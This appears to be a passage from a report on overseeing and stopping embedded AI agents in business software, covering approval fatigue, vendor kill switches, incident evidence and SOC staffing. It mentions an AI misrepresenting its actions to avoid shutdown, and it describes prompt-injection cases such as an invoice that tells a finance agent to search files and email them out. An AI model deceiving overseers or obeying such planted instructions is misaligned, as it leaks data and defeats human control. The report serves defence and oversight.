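Microsoft (2026) illustrates the feature with a finance agent that has tools for customer records and email, similar to the invented company's agent. An attacker sends an invoice with hidden instructions to search the agent's files and email the results. Defender blocks the search before it runs. In another example, Defender blocks an agent from emailing out a sensitive file it has already read. Both scenarios come from the product's vendor and include no figures for missed attacks or legitimate calls blocked by mistake.

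The invented company has to ask the customer-records vendor to add such a check, because its agent runs on the vendor's platform. The company can set a DLP rule on its mail server to hold any outgoing email that contains bank details. But the mail server can't enforce the rule about matching customers, because it has no record of which complaint led to an email.

### What approval steps cost

An approval step lets a person make decisions that a program can't. Wang and colleagues found that 15 of the 21 production agent systems they analysed have a person approve some actions as the agent works. The systems they discuss are mainly coding agents, such as Claude Code and Cursor, so approval may be more or less common in business applications.

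Wang and colleagues conclude that requiring human approval for an agent's actions offers strong protection but demands more of people than any other limit in common use. One programming task can produce dozens of requests, and after a while people approve them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. Many systems offer an "always allow" button to reduce the interruptions, but each click permanently widens what the agent can do. The researchers found only two systems with any way to narrow these permissions again.

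The evidence comes from public documentation and earlier research rather than new experiments with users. It shows that the problem is built into many products, but not how often a tired person approves something harmful.

If the invented company's agent drafts 240 emails a day, staff who read each one for 30 seconds before approving it will spend two hours a day doing so. But a draft can read well and still have the wrong repair history attached, so a proper check means comparing the attachment with the customer's record. At two minutes each, that takes eight hours, and the company might as well have an employee write the emails. In practice the staff will skim. The log will then record that a person approved every email, which could make the oversight look better than it was.

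A company can reduce this burden by asking for approval only when the risk is higher. If a program confirmed the recipient and attachments on 19 out of 20 drafts, employees would spend 24 minutes checking the remaining 12. They might still skim the 228 confirmed drafts for tone and false promises. Wang and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which a risk-based system called RTBAS stopped all the targeted attacks while making the agent only 2% less useful. None of the 21 production systems had adopted it.

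Another proposal is to have a model predict what the user would approve. The best cited result is 85.1% accuracy, or about one wrong prediction in seven. A model trained on hurried approvals may also approve too much.

### What companies say they do

Most companies say they already set an agent's limits according to risk. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security, which sells controls for agents, 53% of respondents said they let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and have people review riskier actions. Another 24% keep a person involved in most tasks, and 13% run agents with full autonomy.

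When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of the surveyed organisations require human approval for the action, 24% require a log entry and 11% block it automatically. A log entry helps an investigation but doesn't prevent the action. If approval comes before the action takes effect, about half of the organisations (38 + 11 = 49%) have a limit that could prevent it.

Even 49% may be too high, because software can only hold or block an action that it recognises as out of scope. In a separate survey reported by TechInformed, only 34% said they check authorisation when an agent attempts a specific action. Another 38% rely on periodic policy reviews and 21% on standing permissions. The samples differ, but some respondents in the Token survey may have been describing their written policy rather than a working control. Similarly, 66% of the Token respondents reported clear guardrails defining their agents'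 boundaries, but a guardrail can be clear on paper without any software to enforce it.

Vendors' figures on how often organisations fail to limit agents need particular care. Security Boulevard's *AI Agents* cites research by MIND, a data-security company, which found that 66% of organisations can't enforce policies around AI agents. MIND has a commercial interest in this finding, and "can't enforce" could cover both a company with no controls and one whose controls miss a single product.

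Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations. Zenity, another vendor of agent security, commissioned the study. An agent can exceed its intended permissions while staying within those it actually has, so the figure may reflect loosely set permissions as much as badly behaved agents.

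### When to block

Automatic blocking avoids approval fatigue, but it can make an agent useless. The title of Townsend's (2026) article, *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value*, sums up this worry among chief information security officers. Wang and colleagues see the same conflict in coding agents, where strict defaults get in the way of the work and open ones lead to incidents.

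Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose a check wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless calls, and one block ends the task. An agent that makes 20 calls would fail on 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, of its legitimate tasks. Employees who lose nearly one task in ten will probably ask for an exception or switch to an agent the security team doesn't know about.

Blocking works best for actions that the company never wants and that a program can identify from the values in the call, such as an edit to the case of a customer who is suing. Approval is better for rare actions that need judgment, such as a large refund. A log entry may be enough for actions that are harmless and easy to undo.

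Closing one case is easy to undo, but closing 43 in one night is harder to undo. The invented company could let the agent close ten cases a night and hold the rest for approval in the morning. If the cases really were duplicates, an employee would have 33 closures to approve at nine o'clock, perhaps as a single batch. If a hidden instruction had caused the closures, ten restaurants would have lost their place in the repair queue instead of 43.

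## Stopping an agent and investigating what it did

At eight in the morning, the analyst at the invented company is looking at 43 closed cases. They could be real duplicates, or they could have been closed because of a hidden instruction in an email or a bug in the nightly job. The customer-records agent is still active, and the next customer email could trigger it again, so she wants to stop it while she investigates.

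Stopping the agent now won't reopen the 43 cases it closed hours before anyone saw the alert, but it protects the cases still open.

### Who may give the order

The agent belongs to another department, so the analyst needs to know whether she may stop it. If the company's incident policy doesn't mention agents, she must find the head of customer service, who is in a meeting until half past nine. Under a better policy, whoever is on shift could pause any agent, and the business owner would decide whether to restart it. A mistaken pause usually means a few hours of manual work, while a late one can do much more harm. Agents that do urgent work, such as sending engineers to gas leaks, need their own rule.

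She also needs someone with the rights to carry out the order. In Entra, disabling an agent's identity requires at least the Agent ID Administrator role, according to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*. Inside a business application, the application's administrator usually controls whether the agent is on, as with the Sales Close Agent that Microsoft offers in preview. The invented company's administrator arrives at nine, so the analyst has to wait an hour.

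An emergency account that can only deactivate agents would save that hour, if the vendor allows one. Some security products also let the SecOps team deactivate agents directly. For example, Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Your SaaS and Data in the Age of AI Agents* (2026) describes an "Unpublish Agents" action that takes an agent offline with one click.

### Switching the agent off

The effect of turning an agent off in an application's console depends on the vendor. According to Microsoft's *Disable an agent*, the disable command in its Azure agent service blocks new sessions but lets active ones finish. A separate command, described in Microsoft's *Stop a session*, terminates a single session and requires that session's identifier. A team that needs an immediate stop should disable the agent before terminating its sessions, because otherwise a new session can start between the two steps.

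Salesforce's *agent deactivate* describes deactivation as making an agent "unavailable to your users". Customers should test whether deactivation also stops an agent that an incoming email can start with no user present.

A block may also cover only some of the places where an agent runs. In the Microsoft 365 admin centre, blocking an agent built with Copilot Studio affects it in Copilot, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 applications. But for an agent built in SharePoint or Foundry, Microsoft says the block affects only its availability in Copilot Chat.

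Even short delays can matter. UiPath's *Settings for AI Trust Layer Policies* (2026) mentions a five-minute cache for governance policies, so a changed policy may take that long to apply. The customer-records agent was closing more than one case a minute that night, and at that pace it would close about six more in five minutes.

The console may also show the wrong status for an agent. In the ServiceNow forum thread *How to deactivate AI Agent*, Balakrishna_ABK reported that an agent still appeared active after being switched off and saved. Another user replied that the screen doesn't always update the underlying version record or the trigger, and advised changing both by hand. One forum thread is weak evidence of a general fault, but an administrator can check in two minutes by sending an email from a test customer and seeing whether the agent responds.

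### Tokens, triggers and other agents

Turning an agent off doesn't necessarily cancel its credentials. Okta advertises its agent deactivation as "an instant kill switch", but the procedure it gives customers is slower. An administrator must manually disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that authorises it. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but its existing ones work until they expire or the administrator revokes them. Nothing triggers deactivation automatically, so Okta tells customers who want a fast response to set up SIEM alerts and keep a written procedure.

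At the invented company, the analyst can disable accounts herself. But the account the agent uses at night is shared with a program that copies orders into the bookkeeping system, so disabling it would stop both. Removing the account's permission to edit cases would be more precise, because the copying program never uses it, but only the application's administrator can do that. Neither step affects the agent in the daytime, when it works through employees' logins, so the company still needs the switch in the application.

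For a wider emergency, Microsoft describes three Conditional Access policies. One blocks tokens for agent identities, another blocks tokens for agents' user accounts, and the third prevents people from signing in to agents. Microsoft recommends running all three in report-only mode first to see what they would break. Doing this during an attack would delay the response, so a company should create and test the policies beforehand. Older agents that Entra treats as ordinary applications need separate rules.

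The administrator also turns off the trigger that starts the agent when an email arrives, and decides what to do with emails that come in while the agent is stopped. Otherwise the whole backlog might start the agent at once when somebody switches it back on.

Other agents may still be working on the same task after the team stops the first one. ASD notes that some agents can create sub-agents for parts of a job, and describes a procurement agent whose output other agents come to trust. A sub-agent may keep running with its own token, or another agent may act on a result that nobody has checked. If the customer-records agent ordered an oven part from a supplier's agent at 2:30, someone will have to phone the supplier. Finding these hand-overs can take hours when the logs don't link them.

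### The work that stops with it

When an agent is stopped, the head of customer service knows better than the analyst what work depends on it. If the agent drafts 240 emails a day and an employee needs four minutes to write each one, stopping it gives the department 16 extra hours of work a day. The department needs a fallback plan, even if it only lists which complaints to answer first.

Microsoft warns that helpdesks and security teams may receive more tickets when features fail quietly because an agent's identity is missing. The SecOps team should therefore tell the helpdesk what it has switched off. Microsoft also warns that blocking agent identities may push teams to build agents under generic application identities, which are harder to tell apart from other software. A stop that lasts for weeks without explanation could therefore widen the visibility gap.

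### Preserving the evidence

Nobody should delete the agent while it is off. In the Microsoft 365 admin centre, deleting an agent built with Agent Builder permanently removes its associated files, which may be needed to explain what it did. The deletion may take up to 24 hours to reach everyone who had access, although Microsoft says they can't use the agent in the meantime.

The analyst saves the audit log, the 43 emails, and the agent's version, instructions, permissions and trigger settings. The administrator has to export most of these. The vendor may hold more records, such as the results of each lookup, so the analyst requests them in writing the same day, before any retention period runs out.

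She can then test the three explanations. She searches the emails for text addressed to an AI model, including text in white letters or in attachments. She checks whether the copying job was running between 2:14 and 2:50. An employee who knows the customers compares each closed case with the earlier one it supposedly duplicated. Running a copy of the agent on the same emails could also help, but the copy may behave differently, so a harmless second run wouldn't prove that the first was harmless.

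Asking the agent why it closed the cases is of little use. ASD warns that an AI system may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown.

If the agent had a Microsoft Entra identity, an administrator could also use Entra to mark it as confirmed compromised or confirmed safe, dismiss the risk, or disable the agent.

### Undoing the changes

Suppose the comparison shows that 31 cases were duplicates and 12 were not, and that no email contained hidden instructions. The agent had treated any second complaint about an oven as a repeat of the first, even when the oven had broken again after a repair.

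The log contains the old status of every case, so customer-service staff can reopen the cases. They could have reopened all 43 at nine o'clock and sorted them afterwards, which seems better than waiting for the analysis because a wrongly closed complaint leaves a restaurant without an oven, while an open duplicate only wastes a little time. If other customers have taken the morning's repair appointments, staff must still call the 12 restaurants and arrange new times.

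An email the agent had already sent would be harder to put right. The company can apologise or ask the recipient to delete it, but can't undo the recipient having read it. The approval step on emails prevented that problem here.

### Two vendors' stop functions

Zoho and ServiceNow both sell business applications with embedded agents, but their stop functions differ greatly. *Managing Agents* describes Zoho's stop functions. ServiceNow uses the name "kill switch" for several functions, which it describes in *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026), the *AI Control Tower release notes* (2025, since updated), and the store page announcing its September release.

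| Stop function | What it does | Drawback during an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Zoho: deactivate an agent | Moves one agent back to the drafts section | Staff must find and deactivate each affected agent |
| Zoho: disable the agent portal | Immediately stops all agents' current and scheduled actions | Removes settings and triggers, may lose data, and can't be undone |
| ServiceNow: kill switch for runaway triggers | Warns owners when a trigger keeps firing on the same records, and can disable it on the third day | Checks once a day, and only warns unless the customer changes the setting |
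| ServiceNow: agent containment | Deactivates and reinstates agents on ServiceNow and Amazon Bedrock, and revokes session tokens through Okta | Has only limited support for Google's Vertex AI |
| ServiceNow: policy-based kill switch | Blocks or kills a session, a device, an agent, a model or everything | Is a first, basic version |

Zoho describes an immediate stop only for the portal, and that stop also removes the agents' configurations. A team might need those settings as evidence, so it should copy them in advance.

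The ServiceNow function for runaway triggers would not have helped the invented company. By default, it looks for a trigger that fires five times on the same record within 24 hours, across at least 25 records, for three days in a row, but the customer-records agent closed 43 different cases once each. ServiceNow designed the function mainly to prevent charges for pointless repeat runs, and a daily check may be fast enough for that. A manager who hears that the company has a kill switch could easily expect it to act faster.

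The other two ServiceNow functions are closer to what most people mean by the term. Fortune (2026) described a stage demonstration of a simulated attack, in which an agent was told to set shipping to $1 and not to log the change. Pressing one button revoked the agent's permissions, traced its actions across the systems it had touched and opened a security incident. With the September release, a policy can also contain an agent automatically once a chosen type of threat crosses a threshold. The demonstration shows what the design is meant to do, but not how quickly the switch would work at a customer with half its platforms unconnected.

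*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents using public information up to the end of 2025 and correspondence with developers. It found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others, including HubSpot's Breeze agents and IBM's watsonx, could work autonomously but had no documented stop option. On some business platforms, customers could only stop all agents at once or withdraw a deployment. The researchers didn't test the products, so some may have undocumented stop controls, but an analyst can't count on finding one quickly.

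### Stopping in the middle of a task

In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that an authorised person should always be able to "pause or shut down a model mid-task" (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, The Next Web). He reasoned that companies can't trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights, yet they give it sensitive data and let it take important actions. He concluded that they should assume any advanced model could be compromised, and use controls outside the model to limit what it can reach and do.

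Microsoft sells such controls, but the last point is sound. An agent can ignore "stop" typed into a chat window, as it can any other written instruction, whereas revoking its token works regardless of how the model responds.

The main difficulty is that an abrupt stop can leave work half done. Suppose the customer-records agent handles a duplicate case by closing it and then copying the customer's message into the old one. If somebody stops the agent between those two steps, the message stays in a closed case that nobody will read. Letting the agent finish would avoid this, but if an attacker is directing it, the attacker may want the task finished.

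Security teams have reason to keep two ways to stop an agent. When an agent is making ordinary mistakes, the team can refuse new tasks and let current ones finish. When it is leaking data or following an attacker's instructions, the team should stop it immediately and repair the half-finished work later. If the analyst can't tell which is happening, an immediate stop is probably safer for an agent that sends messages or money, since those actions are the hardest to reverse.

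Developers can make abrupt stops less harmful. If the agent copied the message before closing the new case, an interruption between the two steps would leave an extra open case, which is only a nuisance. Some software can also group the two changes so that either both take effect or neither does.

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes a framework for evaluating business agents that includes testing, before deployment, whether they fail safely. When an agent lacks authority or its sources conflict, it should refuse the action, pass it to a person, isolate it, narrow it, or keep its output from taking effect. In one example, a finance agent may prepare a $75,000 payment but can't send the instruction until the approval threshold is met. If the agent is stopped before then, the payment hasn't been sent and there is no money to recover from the bank.

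### How many companies could do this

The 2026 AI Pulse Poll by ISACA (2026), a professional association for people in fields such as IT audit, security and privacy, had more than 3,400 respondents. When asked how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, 56% of respondents didn't know, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes and 7% expected it to take longer.

Besides security staff, the respondents included auditors, privacy specialists and people in governance, many of whom would never operate a stop switch. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most Cybersecurity Staff Don’t Know How Fast They Could Stop a Cyber-Attack* nevertheless presents the 56% as a finding about security staff. An auditor who answers "don't know" may work for a company whose SOC could stop an AI system in five minutes. The 56% would be much more worrying if it came mainly from people who handle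 incidents. The question also covered AI systems in general, and switching off a chatbot is simpler than stopping an agent with tokens in four applications.

A second result is harder to explain by job title. Only 12% of respondents told ISACA that their organisation has a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tests it regularly. So of the 32% who believed they could halt a system within an hour, well over half (at least 20% of all respondents) did not report such a process. Some of them may be right, but an untested estimate probably leaves out the time spent waiting for an administrator.

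In ISACA's survey, 43% of respondents were "completely or fairly confident" that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leadership or regulators, while 27% had little or no confidence. Counting the whole 43% as highly confident is generous, given how little many application logs record about an agent's work.

A company can measure how long it takes to stop an agent instead of relying on these guesses. It could pick a harmless agent, start a timer when an analyst asks for a stop, and stop the timer when the agent's last access token no longer works. Running the test once at three in the morning would show how long a stop takes overnight.

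### Retiring an agent

Most agents will never cause an emergency. People stop using them when the project ends or the department buys something better, but their accounts, tokens and permissions stay in place because ending a project doesn't cancel them. Nobody complains about an unused agent, so nobody has a reason to look at it. The person who built it may have left, and a colleague who finds it may hesitate to delete it in case another team needs it.

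Palo Alto Networks describes a typical case in which a team gives a customer-support agent access to the whole customer database for a pilot, and the agent keeps that access after the pilot ends. The company says it recently helped one customer find hundreds of dormant agents. However, it sells the tool that found them, and one customer's experience doesn't show how common dormant agents are.

In the survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) for Token Security, 52% of respondents had a defined process for creating or onboarding agents, but only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning them. At least 31% (52 − 21) therefore had the first but not the second. The press release calls the build-up of old permissions that results from not formally decommissioning agents "retirement debt". Periodic permission reviews were more common, at 68%. According to Token Security's account of the survey,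 just 19% were highly confident that agents are fully retired when no longer needed.

Some respondents outside the 21% will delete old agents informally, and many companies had agents too new to retire when the survey took place in January 2026. The gap is still believable, because employees who want a new agent will push for its approval, but hardly anyone pushes to have an old one removed.

Retiring an agent can follow the same steps as an emergency stop, but more slowly. The owner asks who still uses the agent, and the administrator disables it for a month to see whether anyone complains. If nobody does, the company saves the records it needs, revokes the tokens, removes the accounts in other applications and deletes the agent. Microsoft Entra soft-deletes an identity before deleting it permanently, so an administrator has some time to recover one deleted by mistake. Deleting a blueprint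 also triggers a clean-up of the agent identities made from it and their user accounts, so a team that wants to retire one agent should delete only that agent's identity.

An agent without an owner has nobody to start this process. Microsoft lists agents without owners among the critical items for administrators to review. Automatic rules for idle agents help, but they miss an abandoned agent that still runs every night and sends a report to a mailbox nobody opens. An expiry date set at approval would stop that agent unless somebody asked to keep it.

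## Who does the work: staffing, skills and ownership

A week after the customer-records agent closed 43 cases in one night, the security operations manager at the invented company lists the work the agent has created. Her team has six people, and nobody planned for this work when the head of customer service switched the agent on. Most of the tasks need a decision, a login or knowledge that only people outside her team can provide.

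| Task | Who could own it | Whose help the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent inventory | SecOps, or the identity team that manages accounts | Application administrators, to connect each platform |
| Decide what the agent is for and which records it must leave alone | The business owner | Legal staff, for disputes and personal data |
| Set and review permissions | The identity team for company accounts, the application's administrator for rights inside it | The business owner |
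| Write detection rules and review alerts | SecOps | The business owner, who can tell a real duplicate from a new complaint |
| Test the audit log, the data labels and the stop procedure | SecOps | The application's administrator |
| Approve the actions that the software holds | The business owner's staff | SecOps, to choose which actions to hold |
| Pause the agent in an emergency | The SecOps analyst on shift | The application's administrator, unless the analyst has an emergency account |
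| Put things right with customers and decide on a restart | The business owner | SecOps, for a list of what changed |
| Negotiate better logs and notice of new features | Legal and purchasing staff | SecOps, to say which records it needs |
| Repair faults in the logging and the limits | The vendor | Customers who test and report |
| Retire the agent | The business owner | The identity team and the administrator |

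Most of these tasks are small for a single agent. Suppose the company had twenty agents, and an administrator and a business owner spent an hour together reviewing each agent's permissions every three months. The reviews would take 160 hours of staff time a year, or about three hours a week. Reviewing alerts could take much more time, because every action an agent takes can set off an alert.

### Who thinks the job is theirs

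Splunk surveyed 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering about monitoring AI. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports that 38% said their organisation had not clearly defined who owns this work, and 42% said their main challenge in observing AI was that a different team was responsible for it.

The first answer means that nobody has clearly taken the job, while the second means that somebody has it but the respondent can't get what they need from that team. Splunk did not sample SecOps staff, so some of the 42% may work in companies where the SOC clearly owns the monitoring and the engineers find this inconvenient. Analysts in the same companies might complain about the engineers. The survey is therefore better evidence of friction between departments than of agents that nobody watches. Splunk also has a commercial interest in the subject,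 because it wants to sell monitoring software to both departments.

*AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how friction can arise when an agent gets stuck in a loop and calls an internal system thousands of times a minute. Engineers see a performance fault, while security staff see a possible attempt to overwhelm the system. The engineers would probably restart something, but the security staff would want them to wait until the evidence was saved. A company can decide in advance who leads, but only if it recognizes that both teams will respond.

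In the same survey, 81% said that monitoring AI has pushed their teams to work more closely with security, which could mean anything from sharing a rota to holding longer weekly meetings.

### Staffing before the agents

In Crowley's survey for the SANS Institute, the 444 security-operations practitioners named lack of skilled staff as their top challenge, but only 14% chose it. Such a low figure can come first when respondents spread their answers over many options. The version of the question for senior leaders had twelve options and listed "high staffing requirements" separately from "lack of skilled staff", which may have split concern about staffing. The result is more consistent with many problems at once than with a single dominant shortage.

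In a parallel survey of 69 senior leaders, 59% said management pays close attention to the SOC's hiring and retention needs, compared with 32% of practitioners. Crowley treats the two groups as describing the same organisation, but they were separate samples and may have come from different companies. He also writes that the gap has appeared every year the question was asked, although the survey had no separate module for leaders until 2026. Some gap is still plausible, because the leaders were partly rating themselves. Even among them, 22% said management listens to retention requests but doesn't understand their urgency, and 14% said it doesn't engage at all.

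Permission to hire may be a bigger obstacle than money. When Crowley asked leaders what most limits their ability to fund security priorities, they pointed to headcount limits, hiring freezes and competition for experienced people. He adds that technology budgets move faster than approvals for new staff. A company could easily buy a product to monitor its agents and still have nobody to read the alerts months later.

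An extra analyst would also need the right knowledge. In SANS Institute's separate workforce research, 60% of organisations said not having the right staff was a greater problem than not having enough, and 40% said the reverse. That 20-point gap had been four points a year earlier. At the invented company, a seventh analyst who can search a SIEM but has never handled a repair complaint would struggle with the 43 closed cases as much as the other six.

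Staff could leave if their job consists of dismissing false alerts about an agent, because that work offers little meaning or career progression. Practitioners in Crowley's survey ranked meaningful work (26%) and career progression (24%) as the most effective ways to keep staff, well ahead of money (14%).

Many companies also pay an outside contractor to monitor their systems at night. The contractor's analyst may be the only person watching when an agent goes wrong, but a contract that predates the agent is unlikely to give that analyst access to the customer-records application or authority to stop anything in it. Crowley recommends that companies review outsourcing arrangements they haven't examined for two years, and embedded agents are a good reason to review them sooner.

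### New duties in old jobs

A second SANS survey, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), focused on AI and covered 536 IT and security practitioners whose organisations use it or plan to. It found that 76% of security teams now have a role in governing their company's AI, up from 68% in 2025. The share with a formal programme for managing AI risk barely moved, from 35% to 36%.

Leaders again gave a more positive account. Half of the 57 who answered a separate module reported a formal programme, yet 44% said they were in the early stages of writing AI policy. Some reported both, so a "formal programme" may mean a committee and a draft policy. One practitioner described the role as "Draft governance and provide advice for leadership to ignore."

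Security teams' work under this heading is mostly occasional. The most common activity, named by 30%, was assessing and attacking AI systems to find weaknesses, while only 16% named monitoring for breaches. The invented company would have learned a good deal about its agent's permissions from an assessment in June, but nothing about what happened one night in September.

In 2026, 73% of practitioners said AI had changed their team's training requirements, up from 51% a year before. Many also said AI had changed their jobs, most commonly (50%) by adding AI oversight and integration to existing roles. A company can add these duties without approving a new post, so the work may not appear in any staffing plan.

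These figures cover AI of every kind, including the tools analysts use in their own investigations. An analyst who now checks a chatbot's summary of a suspicious login has an AI oversight duty that has little to do with an agent in the customer-records application. Neither SANS survey measured how many hours teams spend overseeing agents, so they can't show whether the work takes a few minutes a week or is somebody's whole job.

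### Turning alerts into staff

A rough calculation can at least show what the hours depend on. It uses the invented detector from the discussion of false alarms, which raises about 407 alerts for every 80,000 agent actions, about 7 of them real. Suppose an analyst needs six minutes for each alert and has six hours a day for this work after meetings, handovers and breaks:

- Review time: 407 × 6 minutes = 2,442 minutes, or about 41 hours a day
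- Analysts needed: 41 ÷ 6 ≈ 6.8

The company would therefore need nearly seven analysts working only on alerts. This figure is illustrative and covers one working day. If the agents also work at weekends, the alerts would take 285 hours a week to handle. An analyst who works five days can cover 30 of those hours, so the team would need nine or ten people, not counting holiday cover.

The next table shows how the number of analysts on duty changes with the detector's false-alarm rate and the time spent on each alert. The Ponemon survey of overloaded teams implies roughly two minutes per alert, and ten minutes allows a more careful check.

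| False-alarm rate | Alerts a day | Analysts at 2 minutes each | Analysts at 6 minutes each | Analysts at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 87 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.5% | 407 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 11.3 |
| 1% | 807 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 22.4 |

Overseeing the same agents doing the same work can take anywhere from half an analyst to more than twenty, depending on two assumptions. A staffing figure for agent oversight is of little use to a manager unless both are stated.

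A manager can reduce either number. Better records, such as an identifier for the email that started each task, can cut the review time without making the review worse. Telling analysts to hurry also cuts the time, but it can make the review worse without changing how the log looks. With two minutes per row, an analyst could read the 43 rows about closed cases but wouldn't have time to compare any complaint with the earlier one.

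Checking only the actions that change a record or send a message saves much more time. That leaves about 27 alerts a day, which take less than three hours at six minutes each, or under half of one analyst's day.

This leaves out the work that follows when an analyst decides that an alert is real. Finding out what the agent changed, telling the business owner and reopening cases might take two hours per alert. Seven real alerts a day would then add about 14 hours, which is more than two analysts' daily work. Lowering the false-alarm rate would not reduce these hours. To do that, the company has to stop the agent from causing the incidents, for example by narrowing its permissions or holding its riskier actions.

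The invented company has only one agent of this kind. If the agent drafts 240 emails a day and takes ten actions for each, the same detector raises about 12 false alerts a day, which take 72 minutes to review. A team of six can handle that. Twenty such agents would need 24 hours of review a day, which would occupy four of the six people. The company could end up with this workload without anyone choosing it, if twenty departments each switched on one agent without knowing about the others.

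### Whether AI will absorb the load

Vendors propose letting AI review the alerts. Brett Candon of Dropzone AI, which sells software for this, describes the old problem as "too many alerts, not enough humans". Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports Dropzone's finding that 55% of alerts are never investigated or validated, and that only 2% of organisations fully investigate every alert. By this account, an AI reviewer should often be compared with no review at all, so one that gets four out of five alerts right could still be a large improvement.

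It is less clear how many teams already work this way. Dropzone found that 39% of its respondents use AI in full production. According to *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026), Flashpoint's October threat intelligence report found that only 25% of security teams actively use agentic AI for defence. A further 20% were running a pilot, and 35% were considering it over the next one to two years. The two surveys measured different things, because a tool that only summarises an alert counts as AI but not as an agent.

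Crowley's figures also depend on what counts as using AI. In his survey, 79% of practitioners said they use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. The other 43% use them informally. An analyst who pastes an alert into a chatbot may save five minutes, but her manager can't plan a rota around that, and nobody checks whether the chatbot was right.

Only 20% of Flashpoint's respondents had no plans to try agentic AI, so "reluctant" seems too strong a word for the result. The teams that hesitate worry about confident errors. As one respondent put it, "An agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow." That is true when somebody acts on the answer, but less obviously so when the slow alternative leaves half the alerts unread.

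*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail where practitioners trust AI. It draws on interviews with 25 people from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers, managers and security chiefs. The interviews lasted 79 minutes on average. The interviewers asked them to name uses for large language models, rank those uses by impact and feasibility, draw an ideal workflow and then argue against it.

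Participants valued the models for writing reports and summarising news of threats. One engineer's team was testing automatic report-writing at the time of the interview, and later told the researchers it was in daily use. Most participants did not want a model to decide by itself whether an incident was real. A SOC manager had seen a model repeatedly flag the company's nightly backups as suspected data theft, because a large encrypted transfer at night looks like theft to anyone who doesn't know about the backups.

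The same thing would probably happen with the 43 closed cases. A model could save time by reading all the complaints in seconds. But to judge whether the agent was right to close the cases, it would need the rule that a second complaint after a repair counts as a new fault. That rule may be unwritten and known only to three people in customer service. Somebody would have to write it down, and the company could then also give it to the customer-records agent to prevent the mistake.

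The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, and the earliest are dated because models have improved a great deal since then. The interviews mostly concerned general-purpose models and recorded opinions that nobody tested. Thurner and colleagues expect the organisational problems, such as data that a SOC can't connect to the model, to last longer than the limits of particular models. That seems right, because even a better model can't apply a repair rule that nobody has written down.

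Participants rated over-reliance as the most serious of the five risks they were asked about, above invented answers. The SOC manager with the backups said that because the tool works, people skip one review, then another, until the model is making the decisions and nobody has noticed. Others blamed time pressure and fatigue. These conditions also lead companies to buy the tool, so the teams that most need AI review may be the least able to supervise it.

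Some participants disagreed with the cautious majority. One analyst argued that acting late is riskier than wrongly locking an account, because an administrator can unlock it the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees said that automation is essential at that scale, and had already deployed a model to triage alerts about accounts that log in from two distant places within an impossibly short time. Such alerts suit automation because they all look alike, the facts are in the login records, and a mistake is easy to reverse. Some alerts about agents also have these features, such as those triggered by an edit to a case on a forbidden list.

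Splunk's respondents report similarly mixed results from using AI agents. Palmer writes that 86% said AI had made them faster at detecting issues, and 36% called the improvement significant, while 14% said agents had made issues harder to detect and resolve. Pogorelec describes the 14% as people whose recovery from faults became slower. If Pogorelec is right, the two figures may come from separate questions, and a team could be in both groups if it finds faults sooner but takes longer to fix them. Either way, most respondents think they have gained, but 56% of them can't measure the quality of what their agents produce, so the gain is partly an impression.

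Those who lost time often blamed double-checking the agent's answers, which Pogorelec says is now called the "verification tax". Bromiley found a similar problem among security staff. About two thirds said an AI security tool had misled them at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. He writes that teams that adopted AI to reduce their workload often had to check for its errors as well.

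We can estimate this second workload with the same invented numbers. Suppose an AI reviewer correctly dismisses 90% of the 400 false alerts and wrongly dismisses 10% of the 7.2 real ones. That leaves about 46 alerts a day for people to review, which takes under five hours. Rechecking one in ten of the alerts the AI dismissed takes an analyst another three and a half hours. The company needs one or two analysts for this instead of seven.

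The risk is that about five of the 361 dismissed alerts would be real each week. Checking one in ten dismissed alerts would find one of those roughly every two weeks. The team would have a very good record on the alerts it saw but learn about the others only slowly and indirectly. It can learn faster by planting test alerts with known answers, much as it would plant a labelled email to test a DLP rule.

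An AI reviewer is also another agent to oversee, and it has access to sensitive logs. Hidden instructions in an email that it reads as evidence could mislead it too. Several of the interviewed practitioners raised this kind of attack without being asked about it.

AI will probably take over most of the alert reading, and teams that refuse it will leave many alerts unopened. It seems to save work on repetitive alerts with clear answers, but it is much more doubtful whether it saves work in judging if an agent did its business task properly. People will still write the rules, check samples and answer for mistakes.

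### Other claims on the same people

Agent oversight competes with work that has firmer deadlines. In November 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) described companies racing to patch AI-discovered software flaws before attackers could use them. According to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as the year before.

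IT staff install most patches, but security teams usually help decide which ones can't wait and watch the machines that are still exposed. Hurried patches also break things, so when email stops working, analysts have to find out whether the cause is an attack or a faulty update. The US government said it had no indication that November's outages were linked or malicious, but each affected company still had to check.

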